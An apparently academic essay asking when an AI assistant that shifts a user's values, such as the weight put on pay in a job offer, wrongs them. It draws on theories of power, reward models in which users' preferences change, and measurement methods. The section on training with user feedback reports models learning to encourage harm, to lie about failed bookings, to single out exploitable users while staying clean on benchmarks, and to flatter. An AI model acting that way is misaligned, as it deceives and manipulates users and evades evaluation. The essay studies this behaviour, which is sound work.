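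Frankfurt was asking when a person's will is their own, not when someone else has wronged them, but the distinction is easy to turn into a test. An investigator asks the user whether they want to be a person who puts a weight of 0.8 on pay. By this test, the assistant has harmed the user if they say they used to put people first and dislike the change, but not if they are relieved to have stopped apologising for their ambition. The student who came to love poetry will almost certainly approve, so teachers pass the test. It also avoids Hay's charge of condescension, because the user judges the change.

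But an assistant can shape approval too, just as it can shape consent given afterwards. In the job example, it treated a high salary as the mark of a life going well, which bears directly on what sort of person the user would like to be. Brown's own example shows that a casual question may be enough. Brown suggests that the lawyer may have become frustrated only after a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself working as a lawyer. She thought about the question and came to endorse a desire to paint that the conversation had partly created. Brown sees nothing wrong with this, and argues that people learn who they are largely through the advice of others. However, an assistant could just as casually ask the user whether they had always seen themselves as someone who puts their career second. The user might then come to approve of caring more about pay, and so pass the test.

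Asking whether the user approves of their own approval doesn't help much, since the assistant could have influenced that too. Third-order preferences might even make matters worse. Franklin and colleagues note that people seem to want their ethical views to be consistent, and classify this want as a third-order preference. Once w has gone up, someone who dislikes inconsistency may change their ideals to match the new w without further encouragement.

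People can also disapprove of a want when nobody has wronged them. The lawyer's parents may have only hoped. Many people feel guilty about wanting money, and the guilt might come from a strict upbringing while the wish for money is their own. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Some people also have mixed feelings that a yes or no can't capture. Lukes quotes Susan Bordo on women who diet or have cosmetic surgery, many of whom see the cultural pressure clearly and go ahead because their happiness and economic security may depend on it. A user with a high rent might say the same about caring so much about pay.

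### How the want arose

If people can be brought to approve of almost anything, an investigator could look at how a want arose instead of whether the person approves of it now. On this view, shaping a want is wrong if the person would object on learning its history. The philosopher John Christman proposed a test of this kind in 1991. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention, as long as nothing impaired their ability to reflect.

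Franklin and colleagues make a similar point by distinguishing meta-preferences from "preference-change preferences", which concern how wants form. Someone may wish to be more ambitious but not want to become more ambitious through flattery. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who thinks subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with wants whose origin they can't correctly understand. Wants that come from learning something, or from deliberately working on one's own character, don't have this defect.

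To apply the test to the job offer, an investigator could show the user a record of the three weeks. Suppose it shows that the assistant brought up pay sixty times and the partner four times, and that the company earns a fee when users accept jobs. If the user says they would have discounted the talk about pay had they known, the shaping was wrong, even if they still want the job and are pleased that they do. If they are unbothered and say a friend would have done the same, it was not wrong. This test fits Lukes's later idea that people may fail to recognise where their desires come from. Forst similarly observes that showing people how they came to think something is a powerful form of criticism.

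A want can also have a troubling history even if nobody else shaped it. Elster's adaptive preferences are an example. His fox can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour, a change that Elster says happens without the person's awareness. He contrasts this with the deliberate reshaping of one's own desires that Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommend. A user who gave up on having both the salary and the partner might gradually stop caring about closeness, and w would go up whatever the assistant said. If their old concern came back as soon as the employer offered remote work, adaptation would explain the change better than three weeks of talk about pay.

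Elster thinks adaptation is a rival to Lukes's explanation rather than an instance of it. Resignation among subjects may suit their rulers, he argues, but that doesn't explain it unless someone can identify a feedback mechanism linking the benefit to the resignation. He also finds it implausible that rulers cause resignation on purpose, because he thinks people can't produce it by aiming at it, much as nobody can be spontaneous by trying. Lukes agrees that one must not assume resignation is the work of those who benefit, but he sees no reason why others could not deliberately induce it. Lukes has the stronger argument about what is possible, since the difficulty of talking oneself into resignation doesn't show that somebody else can't do it. But Elster is right that a claim about any particular case needs a mechanism.

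Lukes cites figures from the economist Amartya Sen on a 1944 survey of widows and widowers, which the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. None of the widows described their health as indifferent, while 45.6% of the widowers did. Sen interpreted this as quiet acceptance of deprivation. The survey is good evidence that people's reports about themselves can be very different from their actual condition. It can't show whether the widows wanted less, had a lower standard for good health, or thought it improper to complain, and it doesn't identify anyone who caused this.

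One of the women Nussbaum describes is a counterexample to the historical test. She did heavy work at a brick kiln where women were never promoted or allowed to learn the skills that men learned, and she regarded this as natural. Nussbaum attributes her attitude to lifelong socialisation and a lack of information. If she were told that she accepted the arrangement because of how she was raised, she might well answer that girls should be raised that way. Her upbringing would have shaped both the want and her opinion of its history. An assistant could have a similar, smaller effect by praising users for being open to coaching, so that they saw a record of sixty remarks about pay as good service. Christman's condition about reflection is meant to exclude such cases. But to apply it, an investigator must know whether the user's ability to reflect is intact, and so faces Benton's question about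 how much influence must be removed before a choice counts.

The test can also indicate wrongdoing where there was none. A surgeon may discover that her ambition began as envy of a cousin and wish it had begun differently, though nobody wronged her.

### Unchecked power

Under the last proposal, people are wronged whenever someone else can shape their wants at will and without having to answer for it, even if that power goes unused or does them good. The philosopher Philip Pettit and other republican theorists call this domination. (Lukes uses the word more broadly, for power that constrains people's interests.) By Pettit's three-part definition from 1996, which Hamilton (2025) quotes in *Digital Domination*, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other could make.

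The standard example is a slave whose master never interferes. The slave does as they please, but only because the master happens to be kind, and the slave will probably take care to keep the master in a good mood. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, uses a benevolent dictator to make the same point, that good treatment today is not guaranteed to continue.

Hamilton argues that the companies behind social media and advertising algorithms have this sort of power over what people think. He grants that recent research dispels some of the fears about what the algorithms have done, but still finds the power objectionable. He cites an experiment with Facebook's News Feed in which users who saw more positive or more negative posts then wrote posts with a similar tone. The experiment shows that a company can change what users express without asking them, but not that it changed what they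 want. Hamilton also describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted adverts won't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what the algorithm might do. A user who stops mentioning their partner because the assistant responds more warmly to talk of salaries is in a similar position.

In the job example, the company could probably make the assistant dwell on pay, or on family, with a single change that no user would see. If users have no way to discover the change, complain about it or reverse it, the company dominates them. This is true even if the company sincerely believes careers should come first, a case that no theory of manipulation covered, and even if the assistant never mentions pay. The investigator doesn't need to know what the user's real interests are or how w reached 0.8. Pettit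 counts something as interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, so an accidental quirk in the assistant would not qualify. But the company could still interfere on purpose, with or without the quirk.

One objection is that the test condemns too much. Newspapers and television channels have long been able to shape what people think. Hamilton accepts this and replies that one could criticise them on the same grounds. But a close friend may have more influence over what someone wants than any newspaper does, and people don't normally think friends wrong each other merely by having influence. A republican could say that friends lack impunity, since people can argue with a friend or stop seeing them. If so, it also matters whether users can leave their AI assistant.

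Hamilton gives two reasons leaving is not an adequate safeguard. Algorithms are so widespread that avoiding them almost means giving up the internet, and people who leave still live under politicians and laws that other users' opinions helped produce. Neither reason applies very well to the job offer. Somebody can get careers advice without an assistant, and the effect on elections has nothing to do with how much this user cares about their partner. Leaving is harder for someone whose assistant handles their email and remembers years of conversations. Even then, a person would have to notice the influence to have a reason to leave.

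It is also unclear who is dominated and from what moment. Maas discusses Dorothea Gädeke's puzzle about a mugger in a park. If being able to rob someone amounts to domination, the mugger seems to dominate everybody in the park as soon as they walk in. Gädeke's answer is that a mugger dominates only people whom social structures leave without redress, such as a woman in a society where the police won't take her seriously. Maas partly follows her and traces digital domination to an economy that lets companies release new technology with few controls. On that account, the wrong is mainly the lack of regulation, and the assistant's conversations with any one user are only a symptom of it.

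Maas considers power acceptable if something forces its holders to track the best interests of the people under it. This requires transparency, public involvement, and regulation so that the involvement doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. A company that asks users for feedback but may ignore it has given up no power. Maas understands best interests as basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, movement and association, which avoids having to decide how much anyone should care about money. But the user has all those liberties whether w is 0.5 or 0.8. If only basic liberties matter, power over w may not count as domination, and if other interests matter too, someone has to specify them.

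Good oversight could also leave the harm in place. Suppose a regulator audits the assistant, users can see and change its settings, and an independent body hears complaints. The company no longer has unchecked power, but a quirk nobody has noticed could still raise w over three weeks and lead the user to a job they would otherwise have turned down. By Pettit's test the user is free, though they may be just as badly off as before.

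### Where the tests disagree

Only the test of real interests is sure to distinguish the two users with identical conversations, one of whom had always cared most about money while the other would otherwise have stayed. Both approve of what they now want, both might react the same way to the record of their conversations, and the company has the same power over each of them. An investigator who thinks that only the second user was harmed is relying on some idea of what that person would otherwise have wanted, and so can't avoid Benton's questions entirely. But the investigator can narrow them, because it is much easier to say what someone would want if one assistant had talked about something else than to say what they would want free of all power.

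| Test | What counts as harm | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Real interests | The person now wants something they would not choose free of the shaper's power | What the person, or someone very like them, chooses without the influence, and a reason to trust that choice |
| Approval on reflection | The person has a want they would rather not have | Their considered opinion of the want, and a reason to think the same influence did not produce that opinion |
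| How the want arose | The person would object if they knew how they came to have the want | A record of the influence, their reaction to it, and a reason to think they can judge it clearly |
| Unchecked power | Someone can shape the person's wants at will and with impunity, whether or not they do | Who can change the system's behaviour, how much effect that could have, and whether users can detect, contest or escape it |

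## Can an assistant shape wants when nobody intends it?

Theorists of manipulation had the most trouble with the version of the job example in which the assistant dwells on pay though nobody intended it to. If training rewarded this habit, the same reward could produce it in other assistants. But if no person chose the habit, it is unclear whether anyone has power over the user.

### Power without a culprit

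Lukes allows for unintended power, but only among humans. One reason he gives, in the preface that Circus Bazaar printed, is that people who call someone powerful usually mean to hold them responsible. He also cites Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, who argue that large AI models are a cultural technology, like print or libraries. He adds that models can't step back and judge whether a custom is moral. The comparison with print is less convincing for an assistant that sends email and fills in forms. The point about responsibility is stronger, since nobody can hold a chatbot to account as they can a company.

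The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thinks power doesn't always need a responsible agent. She and Lukes debate this in *Nobody to Shoot?*, using the example of older American cities, where poor and Black residents struggle to find decent housing. The title comes from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer wants to know whom to shoot for flattening his house. The tractor driver blames the bank, then says the bank has orders from the East, and finally suggests there may be nobody to shoot.

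Lukes says a landlord who discriminates has power over would-be tenants, and so does an official who could have eased a housing shortage but didn't, even if the official never saw it as a problem. But when thousands of families move to the suburbs for their own reasons and the city loses its tax base, Lukes attributes the result to social structure rather than power. Hayward objects that people made these structural constraints and could change them, so studies of power should include them. One of her examples involves what people want as well as what they can do. The Federal Housing Administration once guaranteed cheap mortgages for white families if they bought homes in racially exclusive areas. This gave the families an interest in property values and exclusion, and people kept acting on such interests decades later, when no agency was telling them to.

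Lukes replies that talk of structure excuses powerful people too easily. After Hurricane Katrina, for instance, some politicians blamed the system for failures that particular officials could have prevented. But he concedes that people who could remedy a problem are responsible for it, and to that extent powerful, even if they did nothing to cause it.

That concession settles much of the unintended version of the job example. Like the families who moved to the suburbs, users who give an assistant a thumbs-up neither intend nor control the overall result. But the company can test and retrain the assistant. On Lukes's terms, it therefore has power over what users want if it could find and correct the habit, whether or not it planned anything. Under Hayward's approach, we would also look at the pressures on the company, such as competition for users.

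Lazar (2024) also argues, in *Automatic Authorities*, that the designers of search engines and recommender systems hold power over users, even if no design decision was meant to change anyone's behaviour. He describes power over people as the ability to affect how well their lives go, change their options, or shape their beliefs and desires. Search engines and recommender systems shape beliefs and desires by selecting what people see. Lazar adds that the number of people affected matters as well as the size of the effect, since a shift of a fraction of a per cent is trivial for one voter but could decide an evenly split election.

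Lazar also thinks an AI system can hold power itself if it substantially affects people, could have acted otherwise and is not under anyone's effective control. He gives ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. That seems doubtful by his own criterion, because the companies can retrain or withdraw the model, even though they can't check every answer. But we can find out whether an assistant's training rewards it for changing users without deciding whether the assistant is an agent. The concern here is that ordinary training might change users' wants without anyone deciding that it should. This differs from the concern about domination, which applies to a company's power even if the company never uses it.

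### How training can reward a change in wants

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and usually adjust it further to produce answers that people prefer. This last step often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model receives numerical rewards and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that never changes.

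Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that rewards never change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions the system can take, and Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in state of mind θ assigns when action a takes the world from s to s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads from world state s and state of mind θ to s′ and θ′. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and a person who has changed can assign a different reward to the same event.

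Suppose an assistant suggests one activity a day and the user always follows the suggestion. At first the user rates a walk 5 and a certain app 3. Using the app once changes the user permanently, and from then on they rate the app 9 and a walk 2. If the developer adds up the ratings as the user gives them, H days earn

walks = 5H

app = 3 + 9(H − 1) = 9H − 6

Over ten days, the walks score 50 and the app scores 3 + 81 = 84. By the user's original ratings, ten days of the app would score only 30.

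The result depends on the horizon, the number of steps that training takes into account. Over one day, suggesting the walk scores 5 and suggesting the app scores 3. Over two days, the app leads 12 to 10, and its lead grows by 4 every day after that. Nobody told the system to make the user like the app, but over two or more days suggesting it scores best because it changes the user, who gives the scores.

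Carroll and colleagues say a system influences someone if the person's states of mind develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and there is an incentive for influence if every policy with the highest expected score influences the person. They prove a theorem about cases with two states of mind and a one-way change between them, as in the app example. If the changed person can give higher average ratings in the long run than the original person would under any policy, then scoring the system on total ratings over a long enough period creates an incentive for influence. In the app example, the changed person's average is 9 and the original person's is 5.

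Shortening the horizon doesn't always help. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but makes users trust a site less, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also leaves time for influence that builds slowly, such as over three weeks of conversation, and for the system to recover any points it loses at the start.

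The same reasoning can be applied to the job offer. With weight w on pay, the user gives the job 2 + 6w points and staying 9 − 4w. Suppose the assistant always helps the user get the option they prefer, and training rewards it with the user's final score for that option. At w = 0.5 the user stays and the reward is 7. At w = 0.8 they take the job and the reward is 6.8, so the assistant loses reward by raising w from 0.5 to 0.8. The reward is lowest, at 6.2, when w = 0.7 and the two options tie. It is highest, at 9, when w = 0 and the user cares only about the partner. This reward therefore favours talking the user out of caring about money. More generally, it favours whichever wants are easiest to satisfy, whatever they are about. If an assistant dwells on pay, an investigator would have to find some other reward that explains it, such as high ratings for cheerful messages about careers.

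### Eight standards and their faults

Developers have alternatives to adding up ratings as they come in. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what a system should maximise when people can change. The table applies these standards to ten days of walks and ten days of the app, assuming that without the assistant the user would take walks and stay the same.

| Standard | Which ratings count | Walks | App | Choice |
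|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's ratings at each moment | 50 | 84 | App |
| Final reward | The user's ratings at the end | 50 | 90 | App |
| Initial reward | The user's ratings at the start | 50 | 30 | Walks |
| Natural shifts reward | The ratings the user would have had without the assistant | 50 | 30 | Walks |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's ratings at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | 50 | Ruled out | Walks |
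| Myopic reward | The user's current ratings, for the next step only | 5 | 3 | Walks |
| Privileged reward | The ratings of whichever state of mind the designer thinks is correct | 50 or 20 | 30 or 90 | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | The ratings of every state of mind, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Allowed | Ruled out | Walks |

Real-time reward and final reward both favour changing the user. Final reward does so even over a single day, because the user rates the app only after it has changed them, and then gives it a 9. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward. The usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, since people compare answers after reading them.

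Initial reward can trap people, even though it seems to remove the incentive to shape their wants. If the user had used the app before the assistant arrived, they would initially rate the app at 90 and walks at 20, and the assistant would keep suggesting the app even if the user later began losing interest. Serving someone's initial wants can also change those wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he then rates every step at −10.

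Natural shifts reward doesn't hold people to their original wants, because it follows how their ratings would have changed without the assistant. But it also doesn't reward an assistant for helping someone develop better wants than they would have had otherwise. And it can lead an assistant to push Derek into poetry, since his ambition would have lasted without any influence. Constrained real-time reward forbids any such push, but it would also forbid a tutor from getting a student to enjoy mathematics. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it permits only doing nothing.

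Under myopic reward, the system chooses walks here only because the app starts with a low rating. It would choose clickbait, and it is less capable because it can't look beyond the next step. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right state of mind, but picking one raises the same difficulties as identifying a person's real interests. Derek's case is also a problem for privileged reward, because satisfying the chosen wants may change them.

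ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that qualify, the designer picks one that can't be improved for one state of mind without becoming worse for another. In the app example, each use of the app loses two points by the original ratings, so only a policy of ten walks qualifies. The user would have taken those walks anyway, so the assistant is useless. Carroll and colleagues accept that such a result may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

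They doubt that a definitive standard exists, but point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without one. That seems right. When the original user and the changed user disagree, every standard either favors one of them or rules out acting, and combining their ratings more cleverly won't make them agree.

### What models learn from approval

An incentive in a formula may not affect how a model behaves after real training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, to say that failed bookings had succeeded, and to agree with extreme political views. When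 users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks. The researchers found similar effects in larger models.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic. The researchers therefore reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training. Approval ratings from conversations with Anthropic's Claude give some evidence of how many real users reward such answers.

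Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in safety data did little to improve the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model discard harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task it led the assistant to stop lying about failed bookings and instead discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

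Asking about the weather comes closest to shaping a want, since a user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to complain about the booking. But it might work by changing what the user believes about the weather. The other results are even further from a change in wants, because the users in the therapy conversations already wanted the drugs, and leaving out risks affects what users believe. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows that training on approval can produce attempts at influence but doesn't show that those attempts would change a person. It also doesn't cover slow influence, because most training looked only one or two turns ahead. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

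Personalised training might make it easier to target people in this way. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, supports personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually turns its own objectives into the user's preferences. Gârbacea proposes keeping facts and safety rules the same for everyone while letting style, tone and emphasis vary, with extra transparency and user control for value-laden topics. But emphasis is what raised w in the job example, and a developer might not think of careers advice as value-laden.

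Researchers disagree about how much approval training contributes to sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them. *Position* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a predictable result of rewarding affirmation, and mentions that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence. An analysis of Anthropic's preference data found that agreeing with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Another study found sycophancy in models before approval training, but this result did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

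Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small open models after each stage of training, measuring sycophancy by how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, and flattered a user who asked for advice. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

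These results make it unlikely that preference training is the main source of flattery in these models. They don't contradict the experiment with simulated users, because Yang and colleagues studied training on fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers, not repeated training on ratings from the people a model is talking to. They also show that other training can have side effects. In a model called OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by only 2.2 points during preference training. It had risen another 11.7 points by the final version, after a stage that rewarded answers a computer could check and didn't use anyone's approval as part of the reward.

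Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences. If so, it is easier to identify who has power in Lukes's sense, because an identifiable company could have chosen different data. But a model that agrees with what someone already thinks may leave their wants unchanged or strengthen them, and tests of sycophancy don't distinguish the two.

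### Constructive alignment

Some researchers want to limit how far a system can move people instead of deciding whose ratings count. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, begin with evidence that people's preferences have layers, from momentary urges to practical goals, identity and values, and that people form them partly by interacting with tools and other people. They think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

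- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject the outcome when they look back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not increase factual errors that affect the person's preferences.
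- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Several of these limits would not stop the assistant in the job example. The user has no new false beliefs, and by the end they approve of taking the job. Inner coherence might even favour the influence, because someone torn between ambition and loyalty has less inner conflict once one of them stops mattering. Bounded influence is the limit most likely to help. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time t as

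Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where π is the system's policy, π₀ is a baseline policy, E is the average outcome under a policy, and d is a distance between preferences. The sum of Δ over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and Δ must never exceed a maximum δ.

Suppose w would have stayed at 0.5 without the assistant but rises to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 over three weeks. The weekly gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, so a budget of 0.5 would rule this out. However, the formula compares only averages. If a policy is equally likely to move w to 0.2 or to 0.8, the average stays at 0.5 and the measured influence is zero, although the user is certain to change. Kanwal and Tran also intend the maximum δ to limit how fast a user changes, but it limits how far the user is from the baseline, and the user could move that far in one day. Comparing the full range of outcomes and separately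 measuring each week's change would fix both problems.

Choosing the baseline and the limits is harder, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention would be wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They call the proposal a sketch and haven't tested whether anyone could train a system to follow it.

### What the formalism leaves out

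In Carroll and colleagues' model, θ includes everything that affects how a person rates things, such as beliefs, moods and hunger as well as preferences. When the user's rating of the app rises from 3 to 9, they may have discovered that it plays music they love, or they may have come to care more about entertainment. The formula is the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call a mere change of belief a change in someone's reward function, but existing methods for learning rewards from people's feedback mix the two. Kanwal and Tran distinguish them in the model by giving beliefs their own symbol, though a system would still have to infer both beliefs and preferences from what people say and do.

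The model also can't directly represent what Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences, because its reward functions, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, can't rate one change of mind against another.

Adding ratings also assumes that a point means the same before and after the change. If each point from the changed user counted half as much, ten days of the app would total 3 + 40.5 = 43.5, and the walks would score higher. The ratings don't show how much those points should count.

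Even if the ratings are perfectly comparable, we can't tell from them whether the influence is bad. Suppose the assistant suggests violin practice instead of the app. The user rates it 3 at first, but 9 after one good lesson, and loses interest in walks. Every calculation comes out the same, yet most people would welcome this change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example of a system that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. The influence can seem desirable if the story is changed and the mathematics is kept the same.

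Finally, the definition of influence depends on what would happen if the system did nothing, and it is hard to say what "doing nothing" means for an assistant. It could mean refusing to answer, giving a shorter answer, or not existing, in which case the user would ask someone else. The user with the job offer might have gone to the friend who loved her own career, and w would have reached 0.8 anyway.

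## What would a measurement have to show?

To show that an assistant changed what someone wants, an investigator has to establish what that person would have wanted without it. Political scientists faced this problem decades ago when they looked for conflicts that power had prevented. They compared similar places, looked for evidence of a mechanism, and examined how people behaved once the power weakened.

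### Looking for conflicts that never surfaced

Crenson's study of Gary and East Chicago offers a comparison between cities and a mechanism for inaction. As Lukes recounts, Crenson first checked that differences in pollution and population could not fully explain why some American cities acted on air pollution later than others. He then described how US Steel kept the issue quiet in Gary. When campaigners asked the company for a clear position, its executives agreed that air pollution was terrible but neither helped nor opposed them. One campaigner thought an open fight would have achieved more.

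But Gary had both a dominant company and a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party. Two cities are too few to show which difference mattered. Crenson therefore analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, and found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Most of his correlations were between 0.20 and 0.40, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation between cities. Lukes admires the study but concedes that the figures support it weakly. Newton objected that by relying on reputations Crenson had concentrated on people's motives and neglected more ordinary explanations, such as forms of city government that cope badly with air pollution.

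Nelson Polsby objected more generally to studying things that don't happen. He argued that every event has infinitely many alternatives, and that an outsider who picks out a few the residents never asked for is likely to prejudice the result. Studying an AI assistant raises the same problem. Suppose an investigator measures ten values after three weeks of conversations, and counts a change as real if chance alone would produce it only one time in 20. If the ten vary independently, the investigator has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one change when nothing has happened. The remedy is to specify in advance which value should change and in which direction. That is easy with directed influence, where someone has told the system to push one way. If nobody has given it such an aim, the influence is undirected, and the investigator has to make a guess and then test it on new people.

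As evidence of how people behave once the power over them weakens, Lukes cites the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who observed that the Church suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution cut it off from its followers. Lukes's own main example is the Indian caste system. Many of the people at the bottom, then called Untouchables, converted to religions that preached equality, including a mass conversion to Buddhism in 1956. These conversions count against the view, common among outsiders, that everyone in the caste system accepts it. Lukes says evidence of this kind is never conclusive. One reason is that new influences tend to arrive as old ones weaken. The converts of 1956, for example, were led by B. R. Ambedkar, who had publicly rejected Hinduism 20 years earlier.

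Lukes recommends John Gaventa's study of the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area in Kentucky and Tennessee, as a fine example of this research. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1982), Gaventa asked why people there mostly put up with unemployment, malnutrition and black lung while a British company and its absentee owners controlled great wealth in land and coal. He looked for the answer in the valley's history. In *Beyond the Prepositions* (2020), he summarises that answer using Lukes's three dimensions of power: over time, elites shaped decisions about resources, kept important issues off the agenda, and instilled a sense of powerlessness and acceptance.

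James Scott replied that Gaventa had underestimated resistance, which people may hide from researchers as well as from elites. Gaventa now accepts much of this. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) describes land trusts, direct action against destructive mining, and two local campaigns that grew into statewide organisations. He also notes that Donald Trump won about 80% of the vote in the valley's four counties in 2016. Someone who looked only at presidential elections would have missed the campaigns against the mining companies. An investigator could make a similar mistake by relying only on what users tell an assistant, so someone other than the assistant should question them in a setting it can't see.

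Power also rarely disappears completely. Gaventa and Schwartzman report in *Power and Just Transitions* that as coal declined in the valley, new forms of power emerged and old ones remained. A user who gives up one assistant may likewise switch to another that behaves the same way.

Neither Crenson nor Gaventa clearly separated what people wanted from what they believed. According to Gaventa, the two statewide organisations grew out of research that documented who owned the land. If that information helped people organise, they may have stayed silent earlier partly because they lacked facts. Lukes says that Gary's residents would have preferred clean air, given the choice "and fuller information". Neither case therefore shows that power had changed how much people cared about anything.

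### A new belief or a new want

The difference is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a user has two job offers and scores each out of 10 for pay and for ties, meaning closeness to family and friends. Job A scores 8 for pay and 3 for ties, and job B scores 5 and 8. The user puts a weight of 0.4 on pay and 0.6 on ties, so

A = 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0

B = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8

and the user prefers B.

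The assistant then points out a fast train between job A and the user's home town. The user had not known about it, and raises A's score for ties from 3 to 7. Now A scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4, which beats B. This is a change in belief, because the user still cares about pay and ties as much as before.

Suppose instead that the assistant gives no new information but talks about pay for several weeks, until the user's weights are 0.7 on pay and 0.3 on ties. Then

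A = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5

B = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9

and the user again switches to A. This is a weight change, and every belief about the two jobs is the same as at the start.

The user turns down B and accepts A in both cases, so an investigator who knows only the choice can't tell what changed. More than one thing may have changed. If the score for ties rises to 5 and the weight on pay rises to 0.55, A gets 6.65 points and B gets 6.35, but neither change alone would have put A ahead.

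### Testing with fresh options

An investigator can distinguish a changed belief from a changed weight by offering the user options that the assistant has never discussed, and stating their features. Suppose job C scores 9 for pay and 4 for ties, and job D scores 6 and 7. A user who has only learned about the train still gives pay a weight of 0.4, so C gets 6.0 points, D gets 6.6, and the user picks D. A user who now gives pay a weight of 0.7 scores C at 7.5 and D at 6.3, and picks C. The train to job A is irrelevant to both jobs, so the user's belief about it can't affect the choice.

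A single pair shows only whether the weight on pay is above or below 0.5. Several pairs can narrow the weight down further. If one option is better on pay by p points and the other is better on ties by t points, the user takes the better-paid option when the weight on pay is above t/(p + t).

| Lead on pay (p) | Other option's lead on ties (t) | Tipping point | Choice at a weight of 0.4 | Choice at a weight of 0.7 |
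|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | Better-paid | Better-paid |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | Closer to family | Better-paid |
| 2 | 3 | 0.60 | Closer to family | Better-paid |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | Closer to family | Closer to family |

Someone who answers as in the last column must have a weight between 0.60 and 0.75. Economists and market researchers use a version of this method called a discrete choice experiment, with real salaries and travel times instead of scores.

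Real people are less consistent than the table suggests. A common way to allow for this is to say that a person picks C over D with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C and D are the total scores and s measures how closely the person's choices follow them. With a weight of 0.4 on pay, C trails D by 0.6 points. If s is 5, the user picks C about 5% of the time. If the user is tired and s drops to 1, that rises to 35%, although the weight hasn't moved. Using several pairs helps, because carelessness pushes every choice towards 50%, while a higher weight on pay pushes every choice towards the better-paid option.

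Even then, the investigator has to assume that people's mistakes aren't themselves biased towards pay. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can infer both how rational a person is and what they prefer from behaviour alone, without making normative assumptions. Asking people directly doesn't fully solve the problem, since they may not answer honestly and the wording of a question can influence them.

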